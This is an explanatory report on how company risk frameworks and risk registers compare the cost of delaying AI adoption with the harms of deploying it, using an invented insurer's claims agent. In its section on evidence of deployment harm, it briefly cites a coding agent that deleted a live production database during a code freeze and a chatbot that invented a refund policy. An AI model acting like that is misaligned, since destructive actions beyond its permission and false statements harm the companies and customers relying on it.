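# How company risk frameworks weigh the risk of not adopting AI against the harms of deploying it

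## What a company risk framework is and where AI enters it

Enterprise risk management (ERM) is the company-wide process for managing and reporting risks to the company's objectives. Several bodies publish frameworks for it, and they all follow much the same cycle. People list what could help or hurt the objectives, estimate how likely and how serious each item is, decide what to do about it, and check again later.

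AI enters this process as two kinds of risk. Deployment harm is any loss, to the company or to other people, that results from the company's use of an AI system. Inaction risk is the loss a company expects from adopting AI late or not at all, because it may lose customers and margin to rivals that adopted it sooner. ERM is supposed to help managers weigh one against the other. The question is whether it does so evenly, or whether its forms, committees and reports push companies to deploy too early, especially when the stakes are high or the system acts on its own.

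Many companies can still choose whether to adopt AI. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of US businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. Every firm counts equally in that figure, regardless of size. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), weighting firms by employment raises the share from 18% to 32%. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues' *Firm Data on AI* (2026) puts the share near 70%, based on answers from executives in four countries.

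### From the claims department to the board

Suppose an insurer's claims department wants an AI agent to settle small claims. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through tools, with limited human approval of each step. Someone in the department has to write a short scenario describing what could go wrong, such as the agent refusing claims it should pay and nobody noticing for weeks. The scenario becomes a row in the risk register.

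The risk register is a table, often kept in a spreadsheet. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, offers a cybersecurity template whose columns would suit almost any risk. Each row describes and categorises a risk, estimates its likelihood and impact, and combines the two estimates into an exposure rating. It also lists the planned response, its cost, the current status and the risk owner, who is the person accountable for the risk. Many companies add one score for inherent risk, before controls are taken into account, and another for residual risk, after they are. *What Boards Need to Know About ERM Oversight* (2026), a briefing from the Institute of Internal Auditors, cites a survey in which 59% of ERM programmes ran on simple tools such as spreadsheets and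 word processors.

A risk team outside the claims department then reviews the row and challenges its estimates. The team asks, for example, whether "unlikely" is a fair guess for an agent that nobody has run on live claims, and whether the impact score covers a regulator's fine. If the exposure is large enough, the row goes to a committee of senior managers, who compare the exposure with the company's risk appetite, which is the amount and kind of risk the board says it will accept in pursuit of its goals. Appetite statements tend to be broad, so managers turn them into narrower tolerances. In an email example from Quinn and colleagues, the appetite is for a service that works most of the day, and the tolerance allows no interruption longer than five minutes in core hours. For the claims agent, a tolerance might cap the share of sampled decisions that a human reviewer overturns.

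The board will probably never see this row of the register. Staff merge the departments' registers, put them on a common scale and pick out the largest exposures for an enterprise risk profile. The directors may see only one line about "AI and automation" with a colour beside it. Managers then receive guidance from above to continue, accelerate, reduce, delay or cancel an initiative. The directors are therefore judging a category, while staff two or three levels below them have the facts that would settle whether this particular agent is ready.

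Most companies fall short of this textbook version. AICPA & CIMA's *Rising Risk Complexity Outpaces Organizations' Strategic Readiness* (2026), a release from two linked accountancy bodies, reports on a survey of 331 senior executives and board-level leaders. Only 30% called their organisation's risk oversight mature or robust, and 29% had formally stated a risk appetite in the context of strategic planning. The Journal of Accountancy's *Risk response often doesn't match the threat or the opportunity* adds, from the same survey, that 43% consider existing risk exposures when they evaluate a new strategic initiative. The executives were rating their own organisations, so the true picture may be worse. Without a written risk appetite, a committee can judge the claims agent only by the opinions of the people present, who usually include the agent's sponsor.

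Companies also tend to enter AI in the risk register as several separate risks. North Carolina State University and the consultancy Protiviti, which sells risk advice, asked executives about their top risks for 2026. The NC State ERM Initiative's *The 3 Categories of AI Risk* sorts the answers about AI into data and cybersecurity, integration with existing systems, and talent. The integration category includes operational disruption, but also low adoption and poor returns, and the talent category includes employees' resistance to change. A good part of what executives file as "AI risk" is therefore the fear of failing to get value from AI, which is closer to the risk of not adopting it than to the harms of deploying it.

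Beasley, Branson and Pagach (2026), in *Executive Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Opportunities and Risks*, surveyed 1,735 executives in autumn 2025 and found that 46% regarded AI as a top-10 risk or a major concern. That figure does not distinguish between concern about harm from deploying AI and concern about not adopting it. Another question comes closer to measuring the second concern. On that question, 30% of respondents, and 38% of those at listed companies, were mostly or extensively concerned that competitors were using generative AI more effectively. Among the 453 respondents who reported that AI was already changing their business model, 69% regarded AI as a top-10 risk or a major concern, and 54% were mostly or extensively concerned about competitors. Some of that difference may only reflect respondents who give high ratings on every question about AI.

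### Who owns the risk and who checks it

Companies usually divide this work according to the Three Lines Model. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) reissued the model in July 2026, and the IIA's *Statements of Position* names boards as its main audience. The first line is managers in the business, who own the risks and run the controls. The second is specialists in risk, compliance and similar fields. The third is internal audit, and Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, stresses that it gives independent assurance without taking over management's decisions. In the insurer, the claims department wants the agent and is accountable for it, the risk team questions the case for it, and the auditors later check whether staff followed the documented procedures.

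How much power the risk team has is disputed. In the 2020 version of the model, second-line functions oversaw the first line. The new wording has them provide expertise, support, monitoring and challenge. Norman Marks, a long-standing critic of the model, welcomes the change in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function* because he thinks a risk function exists to help managers decide well and has never been an overseer. He also complains that the definition now fits half the company, including finance. A company can give its risk team a veto, but the model as written does not, so the decision to deploy stays with management, which also benefits if the agent works.

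The lines also overlap in practice. The IIA reports that 34% of heads of internal audit in its North American survey were responsible for the ERM programme as well in 2025. It asks for safeguards in such cases because the auditors would otherwise be auditing their own work.

### Two errors that look nothing alike

The insurer can go wrong by launching a claims agent that was not ready, or by holding back one that was. Economists have a standard way to put both mistakes into one sum. Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz worked out in the 1980s how an organisation's structure trades bad proposals accepted against good proposals rejected; as *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) summarises their result, a chain of approvers who must all agree stops more of the bad ones and loses more of the good ones. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) writes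 the expected loss in this form:

$$R = (1 - A_G) + \kappa A_B, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\pi_B\, c_B}{\pi_G\, c_G}$$

Here $A_G$ is the share of good proposals the organisation accepts and $A_B$ the share of bad ones. The $\pi$ terms are the proportions of incoming proposals that are bad and good, $c_B$ is the cost of accepting a bad one, and $c_G$ is the cost of rejecting a good one. Suppose one AI proposal in five is bad, and a bad deployment costs eight times as much as a missed good one. Then $\kappa = (0.2 \times 8)/(0.8 \times 1) = 2$, so each extra percentage point of bad proposals accepted costs as much as two points of good proposals rejected, and the company should screen fairly strictly. If a bad deployment costs only twice as much as a missed good one, $\kappa$ drops to 0.5 and the company should screen more leniently.

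Everything depends on $\kappa$, but there is more evidence about the harm of deploying a bad system than about the loss from rejecting a good one. A company that deploys a bad system often finds out. *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (Iyer, 2026) collects public cases. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for a refund policy that its chatbot had invented. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live production database during a code freeze. Each case has a known date and victim, and its cost could be estimated. But when a company rejects a good system, nobody learns that it was good. To estimate the loss, someone would have to compare the company's actual results with those it would have had if it had adopted the system.

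The management scientist Russell Ackoff drew this distinction in a 2006 article, *Why Few Organizations Adopt Systems Thinking*, available from The Systems Thinker, calling the two mistakes errors of commission and errors of omission. Kodak made an error of commission when it bought Sterling Drugs, a purchase that ended in a write-off, and an error of omission when it failed to press ahead with digital photography, which didn't happen on any particular day. Ackoff argued that accountants record only errors of commission, although errors of omission do more to ruin companies. A manager who wants to stay out of trouble will therefore do as little as possible.

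If he is right, company routines should cause too much delay, which is the opposite of the usual worry about AI. But he chose his examples with hindsight, and one of his own observations weakens the argument. In most of the disastrous mergers he cites, the executives responsible ended up with higher pay. Losses that appear in the accounts don't deter executives who can escape the consequences. Companies can also have a strong fear of missing out even when the losses from inaction don't appear in the accounts. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore, one of the experts in MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI-Related Risks Test the Limits of Organizational Risk Management*, gave his opinion in 2024 that for companies "the fear of missing out often dominates".

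The contrast in form is also not quite as sharp as Ackoff makes it. A rival's published results can make a missed opportunity vivid, and some deployment harm is slow and scattered. For example, thousands of policyholders might each lose a small claim they should have won, with most not appealing and no single case important enough to make the news.

### Too early for whom

A deployment is premature when the company deploys in full although a pilot or a delay would have had a higher expected value. There are two tests for this, depending on whose gains and losses count. The private test counts only the company's. The social test counts those of everyone affected, including people who bear external harm, which is the part of deployment harm that falls outside the company and that it does not pay for.

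Take the insurer again, with invented figures. Full deployment would save it $10 million and cost it $3 million in errors and complaints, for a net gain of $7 million. A pilot would save $5 million and cost $1 million, which leaves $4 million. By the private test the company should deploy. Now suppose wrongly refused claimants who never appeal would lose $5 million under full deployment and half a million under the pilot. The totals become $2 million and $3.5 million, and the same decision is premature by the social test. (The insurer might even book those unpaid claims as savings.)

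Waiting may also be the better choice under the private test when going ahead is better under the social test. For example, a hospital may earn little from an AI system that spots disease sooner, while its patients gain a great deal.

Both tests apply to what the company could have known when it decided. An incident alone does not prove that the company deployed too early, because even a careful launch can end badly. A reckless launch can also avoid harm by luck.

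ERM is designed to judge risks mainly by their effect on the enterprise. Quinn and colleagues describe its main purpose, in companies and public bodies alike, as safeguarding the enterprise's mission, finances and reputation. They recognise that a cybersecurity failure can also hurt individuals and other organisations. But outsiders' losses count in an ordinary risk register mostly to the extent that they might lead to a lawsuit, a fine or lost trust for the enterprise. Air Canada faced such a lawsuit and lost, after arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity. Outsiders can suffer serious harm before the enterprise faces any consequences. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, a government system treated averaged income estimates as people's actual income and raised about $1.76 billion in unlawful debts, as Iyer recounts. The system used simple arithmetic rather than a learned model, and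 the people who received the debt notices were the first to be harmed.

### What AI agents change

Risk routines for software were developed for programs that behave in stable ways. A payroll program gives the same output for the same input and changes only when someone releases a new version. The team that wrote the code is responsible for its bugs. Iyer argues that none of these three conditions holds for AI agents.

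The first difficulty is that the agent's actions are open-ended. In a single run, the claims agent might look up a policy, write to the claimant, alter a record and order a payment, choosing the steps as it goes. Whoever fills in the register has to describe scenarios in advance, and nobody can list them all for such a system. Ordinary monitoring is of limited help because it catches crashes and error rates, but a wrong payment that goes through without a technical error sets off no alarm. Ownership is also unclear, since the fault might lie with the model, whoever wrote its instructions, the team that maintains the payment tool or the manager who signed off.

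The supplier is another source of risk, because most companies rent the underlying model and the provider can update it without notice. Iyer cites a study that measured shifts in the behaviour of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023, with no public account of what had changed. At the insurer, a committee could approve the agent in March, and by June the agent might behave differently even though nobody at the company had touched it. Its score in the register would stay the same at least until the next review date.

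Iyer also scores how well different teams' procedures would catch such failures, but those scores come from a model built on constructed scenarios and do not measure real companies. The incidents show that the failures happen, but not how often. A company can also regain some of the old stability by having a person approve anything irreversible or by insisting on a fixed version of the model. But approvals take staff time, which the claims department probably wanted an agent to save.

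## What the risk standards say about failing to act

The insurer's risk team, like most, borrowed its register and appetite statement from published standards. The best-known general standards are ISO 31000 and COSO's ERM framework, and newer ones deal only with AI. It is about half right to say that the general standards make room for inaction risk and the AI standards are lists of controls on harm.

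### Risk as a good or bad surprise

ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018), from the International Organization for Standardization, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". A note adds that an effect is a deviation from the expected and can be positive, negative or both. The definition therefore covers an AI claims agent that does better than forecast as well as one that refuses valid claims, though most people use "risk" only for bad outcomes.

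Another of ISO's notes, more relevant to inaction, defines an event to include something expected that does not happen. Suppose the insurer's three-year plan assumes that the cost of handling a claim will fall by a fifth, and a committee then turns down the agent that was supposed to reduce it. The cost stays the same, which is an event with a consequence for an objective, so it belongs in the register as much as a fraud or an outage does.

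The standards count inaction as a risk only if it could affect a company's objectives. If the plan never mentioned cheaper claims handling, shelving the agent leaves no objective unmet, so there is no risk to record. A company that has written AI into its strategy will therefore find many risks in not adopting it, while a company that hasn't will find none, even if both later lose the same number of customers.

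ISO 31000 has no method for estimating a gain that a company passes up. Its options for treating risk include taking on more risk to pursue an opportunity and avoiding a risk by deciding not to start the activity. Deciding not to start can also create a risk. ISO 31000's definition of risk would cover this, but the person filling in the risk register has to notice it without guidance from the standard.

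The text may change, because ISO's catalogue entry for a third edition of *Risk management* lists a committee draft that will replace the 2018 version. The Serbian standards institute's copy of the entry gives 1 March 2026 as the closing date for comments.

### What COSO means by "pursue"

COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, is a joint venture of five accounting, finance and audit bodies, including the IIA. Its 2004 ERM framework defined risk as the possibility of an event that would adversely affect objectives. The 2017 edition dropped "adversely", which brought the definition close to ISO's.

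COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017, executive summary) goes further than ISO by stating that every alternative strategy has its own risk profile, and that the board and management have to judge whether the strategy fits the company's risk appetite. Keeping human claims handlers is one such strategy. An insurer that took this literally would write a risk profile for it, including rising costs and departing customers, and compare it with the profile for the agent.

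COSO also concedes that companies often don't work this way. They tend to evaluate risk mainly by its effect on a strategy they have already chosen. Delay therefore looks like a risk if the strategy is "AI first", while the AI agent looks like one if the strategy doesn't mention AI.

The 2017 framework also added "pursue" to the existing responses to risk, which were to accept, avoid, reduce or share it. *Realize the Full Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Calagna, Cassidy and Park, 2021), a paper COSO commissioned from Deloitte, applies the term to AI. A company that pursues a risk accepts more of it in return for better performance, while staying within its tolerance. It might use a model more widely or make it more complex. The insurer, for example, might raise the limit on claims its agent can settle from $1,000 to $5,000.

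This lets managers take a risk, but it doesn't require anyone to estimate what the company would lose by leaving the limit at $1,000. The same list's definition of "avoid" is even more awkward, because Calagna and colleagues describe it as action that removes the risk, which may mean not using the AI model. Rejecting an agent then seems to remove the risk, so staff can close the row, and no rule requires them to open another for the business the insurer may lose. Management also generally needs the board's approval to accept a risk outside the company's appetite, but the list has no matching rule for forgoing a gain.

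Unlike the list, the text around it presents slow adoption as a risk. Calagna and colleagues cite a Deloitte survey in which 56% of AI adopters said their organisation was slowing adoption because of emerging risks. They reply that this "may not be feasible for long" if organisations want to remain competitive, and that managing the risks better may be more prudent than "tapping the brakes". This is a plain statement of inaction risk, but it comes from a firm that sells advice on AI and on risk, and no estimate supports it. The paper's own list of AI risks covers bias, unexplainable outputs, misuse of data, attacks and stresses on society, but not falling behind competitors. A checklist question does prompt companies to weigh risks and rewards when they decide whether to go ahead with a use of AI, but the paper gives no method for doing so.

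### What the AI standards add

NIST published version 1.0 of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework draws on ISO 31000 for its account of risk, in which the effects of an AI system can be good or bad. It sets out dozens of outcomes for an organisation to reach, several of which bear on whether to go ahead with a system. Under these, staff document the benefits they expect and the costs, including non-monetary ones, that errors could bring. They compare both with suitable benchmarks and consider workable alternatives that don't use AI. The organisation then determines whether the system achieves its purpose and whether development or deployment should proceed. NIST also warns that trying to eliminate negative risk entirely can be counterproductive.

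The framework is still more definite about when to stop using AI than about when to start. If a system's risk is unacceptable, for example because severe harm is already under way, NIST says development and deployment should cease safely until people can manage the risk. The framework has no equivalent rule for when the losses from delay become too great. It suggests mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting high-priority risks, but omits "pursue", which COSO includes as a response.

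A company that documents the benefits of an AI system has done part of the work of recording inaction risk. The two figures can differ, though, because the company's position may change while it waits. Let $V_0$ be the company's profit today, $V_D$ its profit later if it deploys and $V_N$ its profit later if it does not. Then

$$V_D - V_N = (V_D - V_0) + (V_0 - V_N)$$

The left side is the cost of not deploying. The first bracket is the benefit measured against today, as a business case often presents it. The second is what the company loses from its current position by not deploying. Suppose the insurer earns $50 million now and would earn $57 million with the agent, but only $46 million without it, because rivals with cheaper claims handling cut their premiums. The benefit in the business case is $7 million, but the cost of not deploying is $11 million. If the rivals' agents perform badly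 instead and some of their customers move to the insurer, $V_N$ might be $52 million, and not deploying would cost only $5 million.

A company can just as easily make the opposite mistake and count the harm of not adopting AI twice. If the business case already compares the agent with the pessimistic forecast of $46 million, its $11 million benefit includes the $4 million loss from falling behind competitors. A separate risk register entry for "falling behind competitors" would count that $4 million again. None of the standards warns against this double counting, which makes deployment look better than it is.

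ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is a management-system standard, so auditors can certify a company against it. Like ISO's standards for quality and information security, it requires the organisation to determine its risks and opportunities and to plan actions for both. The company must also assess the likelihood and consequences of its risks, write a treatment plan, and check the plan against a reference list of 38 controls, but the standard has no comparable assessment or list for opportunities. A certification auditor would therefore have little reason to object if a company had never estimated what it would lose by delaying AI adoption. ISO's *Management System to address risks and opportunities* describes a planned standard, number 31011, that may help by explaining how users of management-system standards should handle both risks and opportunities. The planned standard was at an early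 stage in February 2026.

ISO/IEC 42001 covers outsiders better than the general standards do. It requires an impact assessment that covers the consequences of an AI system for individuals, groups and societies. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on how to do the assessment, including describing benefits as well as harms to the people affected. Staff at the insurer would write down that claimants might get their money days sooner after a flood, and that some might be wrongly refused. This is useful for the social test, since claimants also lose something when a good system goes unused. But the assessment starts from a system that somebody proposes to build or use, so if nobody at the insurer proposes the agent, staff won't record the faster payments.

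### COSO's guidance of 2026

COSO returned to AI in February 2026 with guidance on internal control, meaning the checks that keep a company's operations, reporting and compliance reliable. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (Emett, 2026) sorts the uses of generative AI into eight capabilities and lists risks, controls and metrics for each. For the capability that covers automatic processing of insurance claims, the risks include misclassified transactions and "threshold creep leading to over-automation", but not under-automation. The suggested metrics are the share of automatic transactions within tolerance, the age of unresolved exceptions, and how often people reverse or override the system.

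Emett wants companies to ask whether generative AI is the right tool before they assess its risks, because rule-based automation or older machine learning may be more reliable. The question is sensible, but companies don't have to estimate what they give up by choosing a simpler tool or none at all. The guidance also tells companies to keep an inventory of "active and planned" uses. A use that a committee has rejected is neither active nor planned, so the company may keep no record of it or of what it might have earned.

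The same document handles opposite errors quite well elsewhere, advising companies that use AI to watch for anomalies to set acceptable rates for both false alarms and missed cases. Nobody applies this idea to the decision to adopt AI. In the guidance, Emett welcomes the acceleration of AI use and lists adoption rates among the outcomes that performance objectives may cover. A manager could therefore have a target for adoption and a list of controls for harm, but no common scale for comparing them.

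*From Guidance to Action*, COSO's May 2026 paper on ERM in general, comes closer to the question. Written by Luttenton, Samp and Stone of the consultancy Crowe, it argues that when companies ignore the upside, "the risk isn't just loss, it's the value left on the table". It proposes five questions for any major initiative, one of which is what outcomes would make the initiative unacceptable or leave meaningful upside uncaptured. It also recommends replacing the single score for a risk with a few scenarios, each with a range of outcomes, and agreeing in advance on triggers that force a rethink.

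A committee could apply all of this to a decision to wait. For example, the insurer might reject the agent in March and agree to reconsider if two rivals cut their claims costs by a tenth. But Luttenton and colleagues mostly apply their triggers to approved projects, and they don't tell anyone to record the losses from rejecting or delaying a project. Neither of the 2026 papers, then, calls for companies to record the losses from not using AI.

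The paper gives five ERM success stories in which risk work influenced a decision or an outcome. An energy company left a product line, a financial firm stopped doing business with a broker facing bribery charges, and a transport company took a more measured approach to a project. A technology company dealt with weaknesses in its software, and a healthcare organisation used a risk workshop to inform its strategic plan. None of the five is a clear case of a company acting sooner or taking more risk. Five chosen examples can't show a general pattern, but one might have expected a paper that sets out to promote value creation to include at least one such case.

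A longer profile in the same paper describes a chief risk officer at a retail brokerage who looked for "a pathway to yes" and sometimes told colleagues to take more risk. But he won his credibility by recording operational losses and reducing them. The profile doesn't mention a similar record of products the brokerage should have launched but didn't.

The paper also reports a January 2026 survey by COSO and Crowe, in which only 7% of ERM programmes were fully integrated into strategy decisions. Asked how colleagues most commonly saw the programme, 54% of respondents said as a compliance or assurance function and 28% said as a strategic partner. Nearly all (98%) thought ERM should play a more strategic role, but they were risk leaders and practitioners, whose own standing would rise if it did. The paper does not give the number of respondents.

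Lamb (2026), in *COSO Releases Board Governance and ERM Guidance*, an article in the IIA's magazine, takes the findings as evidence that ERM programmes have little influence on business decisions. That goes a bit far, because a programme can stop a bad project without being fully integrated. The 7% figure better supports the narrower claim that most companies choose their strategy at least partly outside the ERM process. Under COSO's framework, inaction risk would come up during that choice.

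### When governments call slow adoption a problem

Governments have been blunter than the standard-setters. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025 identifies the "limited and slow adoption of AI", particularly in large, established organisations, as the bottleneck to getting the most from the technology. It attributes this to distrust, complicated regulation and a lack of clear standards for governance and risk mitigation, among other things. The plan sets out policy for the whole economy and places no duty on individual companies to adopt AI.

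The US Office of Management and Budget's April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, is binding only on federal agencies. It directs them to remove barriers to using AI and sets minimum safeguards for high-impact uses, such as testing before deployment. An agency's chief AI officer may waive a safeguard for a particular system after determining in writing that complying would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. This written determination is required for waiving a safeguard, but not for rejecting a system.

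British financial supervisors have a more indirect reason to care about non-adoption. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 gave the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority a secondary objective to support growth and international competitiveness, which is harder to meet if banks and insurers forgo useful technology. But this duty applies only to the supervisors and doesn't oblige an insurer to put non-adoption in its risk register.

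### The texts side by side

| Text | Does it admit inaction risk? | Method for scoring it | Method for setting it against harm | Does it count outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 | By implication, as an expected event that does not happen | None | None; each organisation sets its own criteria | Through objectives, obligations and stakeholders' views |
| COSO ERM framework | By implication, in the risk profile of each alternative strategy | None | Comparison with risk appetite | Mostly through mission, values and trust |
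| Calagna and colleagues | Yes, as lost competitiveness | None | A prompt to weigh risk and reward | Yes, mainly as fairness and privacy |
| NIST AI framework | Partly, through benefits and non-AI alternatives | None | A decision on whether to proceed, with no formula | Yes, directly |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Only under "opportunities" | None | None | Yes, through an impact assessment |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Partly, as benefits to those affected | None | Benefits and harms in one assessment | Yes, as its main subject |
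| Emett | No | None | None | Partly, through bias, privacy and disclosure |
| Luttenton and colleagues | Yes, as upside left uncaptured | None, though scenarios and ranges could serve | Explicit trade-offs and triggers | Only through reputation and the licence to operate |

Only Emett's guidance, which is a catalogue of controls, clearly shows the expected split between general and AI standards. NIST's framework gives more guidance on the decision to proceed than ISO 31000 does. The contrast between definitions and procedures is sharper. Nearly every text has a definition or principle broad enough to cover the risk of inaction, but none has a procedure for scoring it, while the AI standards in particular have many procedures for harm.

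A company that relied on the general standards alone would define risk broadly but focus on its own losses rather than those of outsiders. The AI standards take better account of outsiders, such as the claimants who never appeal. Anyone who wants companies to take inaction more seriously would therefore do better to add to the AI standards than to rely on the general ones.

### Leaving the weighing to the board

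Standard-setters can reasonably reply that this weighing isn't their job. ISO expects companies to adapt its guidelines, and it makes top management and oversight bodies responsible for deciding how much and what type of risk to take. COSO says that ERM is not a checklist, and NIST's framework does not prescribe a risk tolerance. COSO also published separate advice for directors this year, which RSM's *COSO issues guidance on GenAI, governance and decision confidence* (2026) describes as 12 principles for assessing whether a board's governance model is still fit for purpose. In the notation used earlier, $\kappa$, the weight on accepting bad proposals relative to rejecting good ones, is bound to differ between a hospital and a greeting card company, so a standard that set one value for every company would be wrong for almost all of them.

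This is a good reason to leave out the weights, but it doesn't explain why the standards also leave out $c_G$, the cost of rejecting a good proposal. A board needs some idea of $c_G$ to choose a sensible $\kappa$, and no standard in the table has staff send the board an estimate. ISO or NIST could ask for one line on the cost of delay, with a range and the estimator's name, and directors could still give it no weight.

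The gap could lead companies to deploy AI too late or too early. A register that omits missed gains should make directors wait too often, as Ackoff would predict. But directors can also hear about the risk of inaction elsewhere, for example from a chief executive worried about a competitor or in a supplier's sales presentation. Nobody has then given that risk a likelihood, an owner or a review date, and the risk team has no register entry to challenge. An insurer could follow every standard in the table and still deploy its agent too early, because its risk team tested only the arguments for caution.

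## How a risk register scores the two risks

Each entry in a risk register usually gets a score, and high scores get the attention of senior managers. Companies commonly place a risk in a likelihood band and an impact band, each numbered from 1 to 5, and multiply the two numbers. With this method, the risk of adopting AI too late can easily outrank a rare but ruinous failure of an AI agent, even when the failure has the larger expected loss. But this happens only if someone has entered the risk of late adoption, and otherwise the register contains only reasons for caution.

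### From a worry to a score

Scoring starts with the scenario in the register row. In the template from Quinn and colleagues, the scenario should give the source of uncertainty, the conditions that make trouble possible, the resources affected and the likely result. "I'm worried about floods" is too vague for a risk team to estimate. A usable scenario for the claims agent might be that the supplier updates the model, and the agent starts to misread an exclusion clause and refuses valid claims for six weeks before anyone notices. The insurer then pays compensation and a fine, and loses customers.

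Someone next estimates how likely this is and what it would cost. If both estimates are numbers, the exposure is

$$E = p \times c$$

where $p$ is the probability of the event over some period and $c$ is the loss if it happens. Quinn and colleagues prefer numbers where the data allow them. They also accept words such as "low" and "high", which staff combine in a grid called a risk matrix. A common shortcut is to number the bands and multiply them, so that the score is $S = L \times I$, where $L$ is the likelihood band and $I$ the impact band. The insurer might use this invented scale:

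| Band | Chance in a year | Loss if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 5% | Under £0.5m |
| 2 | 5% to 20% | £0.5m to £2m |
| 3 | 20% to 50% | £2m to £10m |
| 4 | 50% to 80% | £10m to £50m |
| 5 | Over 80% | Over £50m |

The risk team scores the scenario twice, first without safeguards and then with them. Suppose that without safeguards the agent has an 8% chance each year of a failure costing £200 million. This puts it in likelihood band 2 and impact band 5, for an inherent score of 10. The claims department proposes a daily staff check on a sample of refused claims, which it expects to stop three in four failures. That would reduce the chance to 2%, which lowers the likelihood band to 1 and gives a residual score of 5.

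Finally, the team compares the residual score with the company's risk appetite. In an example from Quinn and colleagues, the organisation must avoid any risk that is rated high on both scales and would cost more than $500,000. The insurer's board might instead ask the executive committee to review every score of 10 or more and every possible loss above £50 million. The claims agent scores only 5 out of a possible 25, but it would go to the committee because its possible loss is above £50 million.

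### Where a lost opportunity would go

The same template can also record the risk of inaction, and Quinn and colleagues are more explicit about this than ISO or COSO. They want companies to identify risks such as "failing to pursue an opportunity", and the impact column can list benefits as well as losses. They say a company that avoids a risk should consider the cost of the opportunity it gives up. They also recommend reviewing missed opportunities, including those missed through excessive caution.

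US federal agencies must include opportunities in their enterprise risk profiles. Other organisations can choose whether to record them, and Quinn and colleagues allow a separate register for opportunities because these often need a slightly different scale. But if the insurer kept two registers with different scales, nobody could compare a 12 on one with a 5 on the other. An entry about the same £3 million may also go into either register depending on its wording, since "we could save £3 million with an agent" sounds like an opportunity and "we could lose £3 million without one" sounds like a risk.

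The cost column also has a gap, because it covers the cost of applying a response. Refusing the agent costs almost nothing to carry out, so an analyst could reasonably enter zero and leave out the forgone £3 million.

### The insurer's two rows

Suppose the strategy team does enter the risk of not adopting AI in the main register. The team estimates a 60% chance each year that rivals with cheaper claims handling will cost the insurer £5 million. These figures are invented, like those for the agent.

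| Row | Chance in a year | Loss | Bands | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not adopting the agent | 60% | £5m | 4 × 3 | 12 | £3m |
| Serious agent failure | 2% | £200m | 1 × 5 | 5 | £4m |

The register ranks inaction first, with more than twice the score of agent failure. But deploying the agent would remove at most £3 million of expected loss and add £4 million, so the insurer would be at least £1 million a year worse off on average.

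The register can also lead the committee to reject a deployment that would benefit the insurer. Suppose nobody enters the inaction row, better testing cuts the chance of a serious failure to 0.5%, and the agent would prevent only half of the £3 million loss from inaction. The expected loss from deployment is then £1 million, so deploying the agent would leave the insurer £0.5 million a year better off. But the committee sees only the row showing a possible loss of £200 million, and may well refuse.

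The failure row scores 5 in both versions, although its expected loss has fallen by three quarters. To see why this matters, let $q$ be the chance of the inaction loss, $D$ its size and $a$ the share of it that the agent would prevent. On average, deploying pays when $pc < aqD$, or

$$p < \frac{aqD}{c}$$

This limit is $3/200$, or 1.5%, if the agent prevents the whole loss, and 0.75% if it prevents half. Both fall in the lowest likelihood band (zero to 5%), so the score can't show whether the agent is safe enough to be worth deploying.

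### What the bands hide

In his 2008 article *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Tony Cox called this weakness range compression, meaning that very different risks receive the same rating. On the insurer's scale, a 90% chance of losing £300,000 also scores 5, although its expected loss is about a fifteenth of the £4 million from agent failure. According to a 2009 post on the blog Eight to Late, *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis*, Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of risks.

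His most striking result is that a matrix can do worse than a coin toss when impact rises as likelihood falls. Suppose likelihood $p$ and impact $x$ are measured from 0 to 1, anything below 0.5 counts as "low", and all the risks lie on the line $p = 0.75 - x$. Risks with $x$ between 0.25 and 0.5 are low on both measures, so the matrix ranks them at the bottom. All the others are high on one measure, so they rank higher. But the expected loss, $x(0.75 - x)$, is above 0.125 for the first group and below 0.125 for the rest. The matrix therefore gets every comparison between the two groups wrong, while a coin toss would get half of them right.

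Few real registers will be this bad, but Eight to Late (2009) notes that mixtures of likely small risks and unlikely large ones are quite common. The insurer's two rows are one such mixture.

Multiplying band numbers also introduces an error, because the numbers give only an order. Wolters Kluwer, which sells software and information services, compares it to claiming that 70 degrees is twice as hot as 35. Suppose each step up either scale means a tenfold increase. A risk in band 3 for both likelihood and severity then has the same expected loss as one in band 1 for likelihood and band 5 for severity. The first scores 9 and the second 5, so multiplying favours middling risks over rare, severe ones. Adding the bands would give both risks a 6.

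These errors favour deployment when inaction would probably cause a moderate loss and agent failure would be rare but hugely damaging. They favour inaction when a company fears a small chance of losing its whole market and expects its agent to make frequent, minor mistakes. Some companies also colour every top-impact cell red regardless of likelihood, which protects against ruinous failures but may block a good system whose failures are extremely unlikely.

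Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner who still finds matrices useful, accepts that they can give misleading ratings when the people using them are inexperienced, biased or pursuing an agenda. In a reply to Cox, Talbot objects that the article's only table of consequences is a poor example and that the article lacks proper definitions of likelihood. Better definitions would help, but Eight to Late cites research in which people interpreted verbal descriptions very differently even when they had guidelines. Even the insurer's bands, which have exact numerical limits, put a 2% risk and a 0.5% risk in the same band.

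### Credit for controls that nobody has tested

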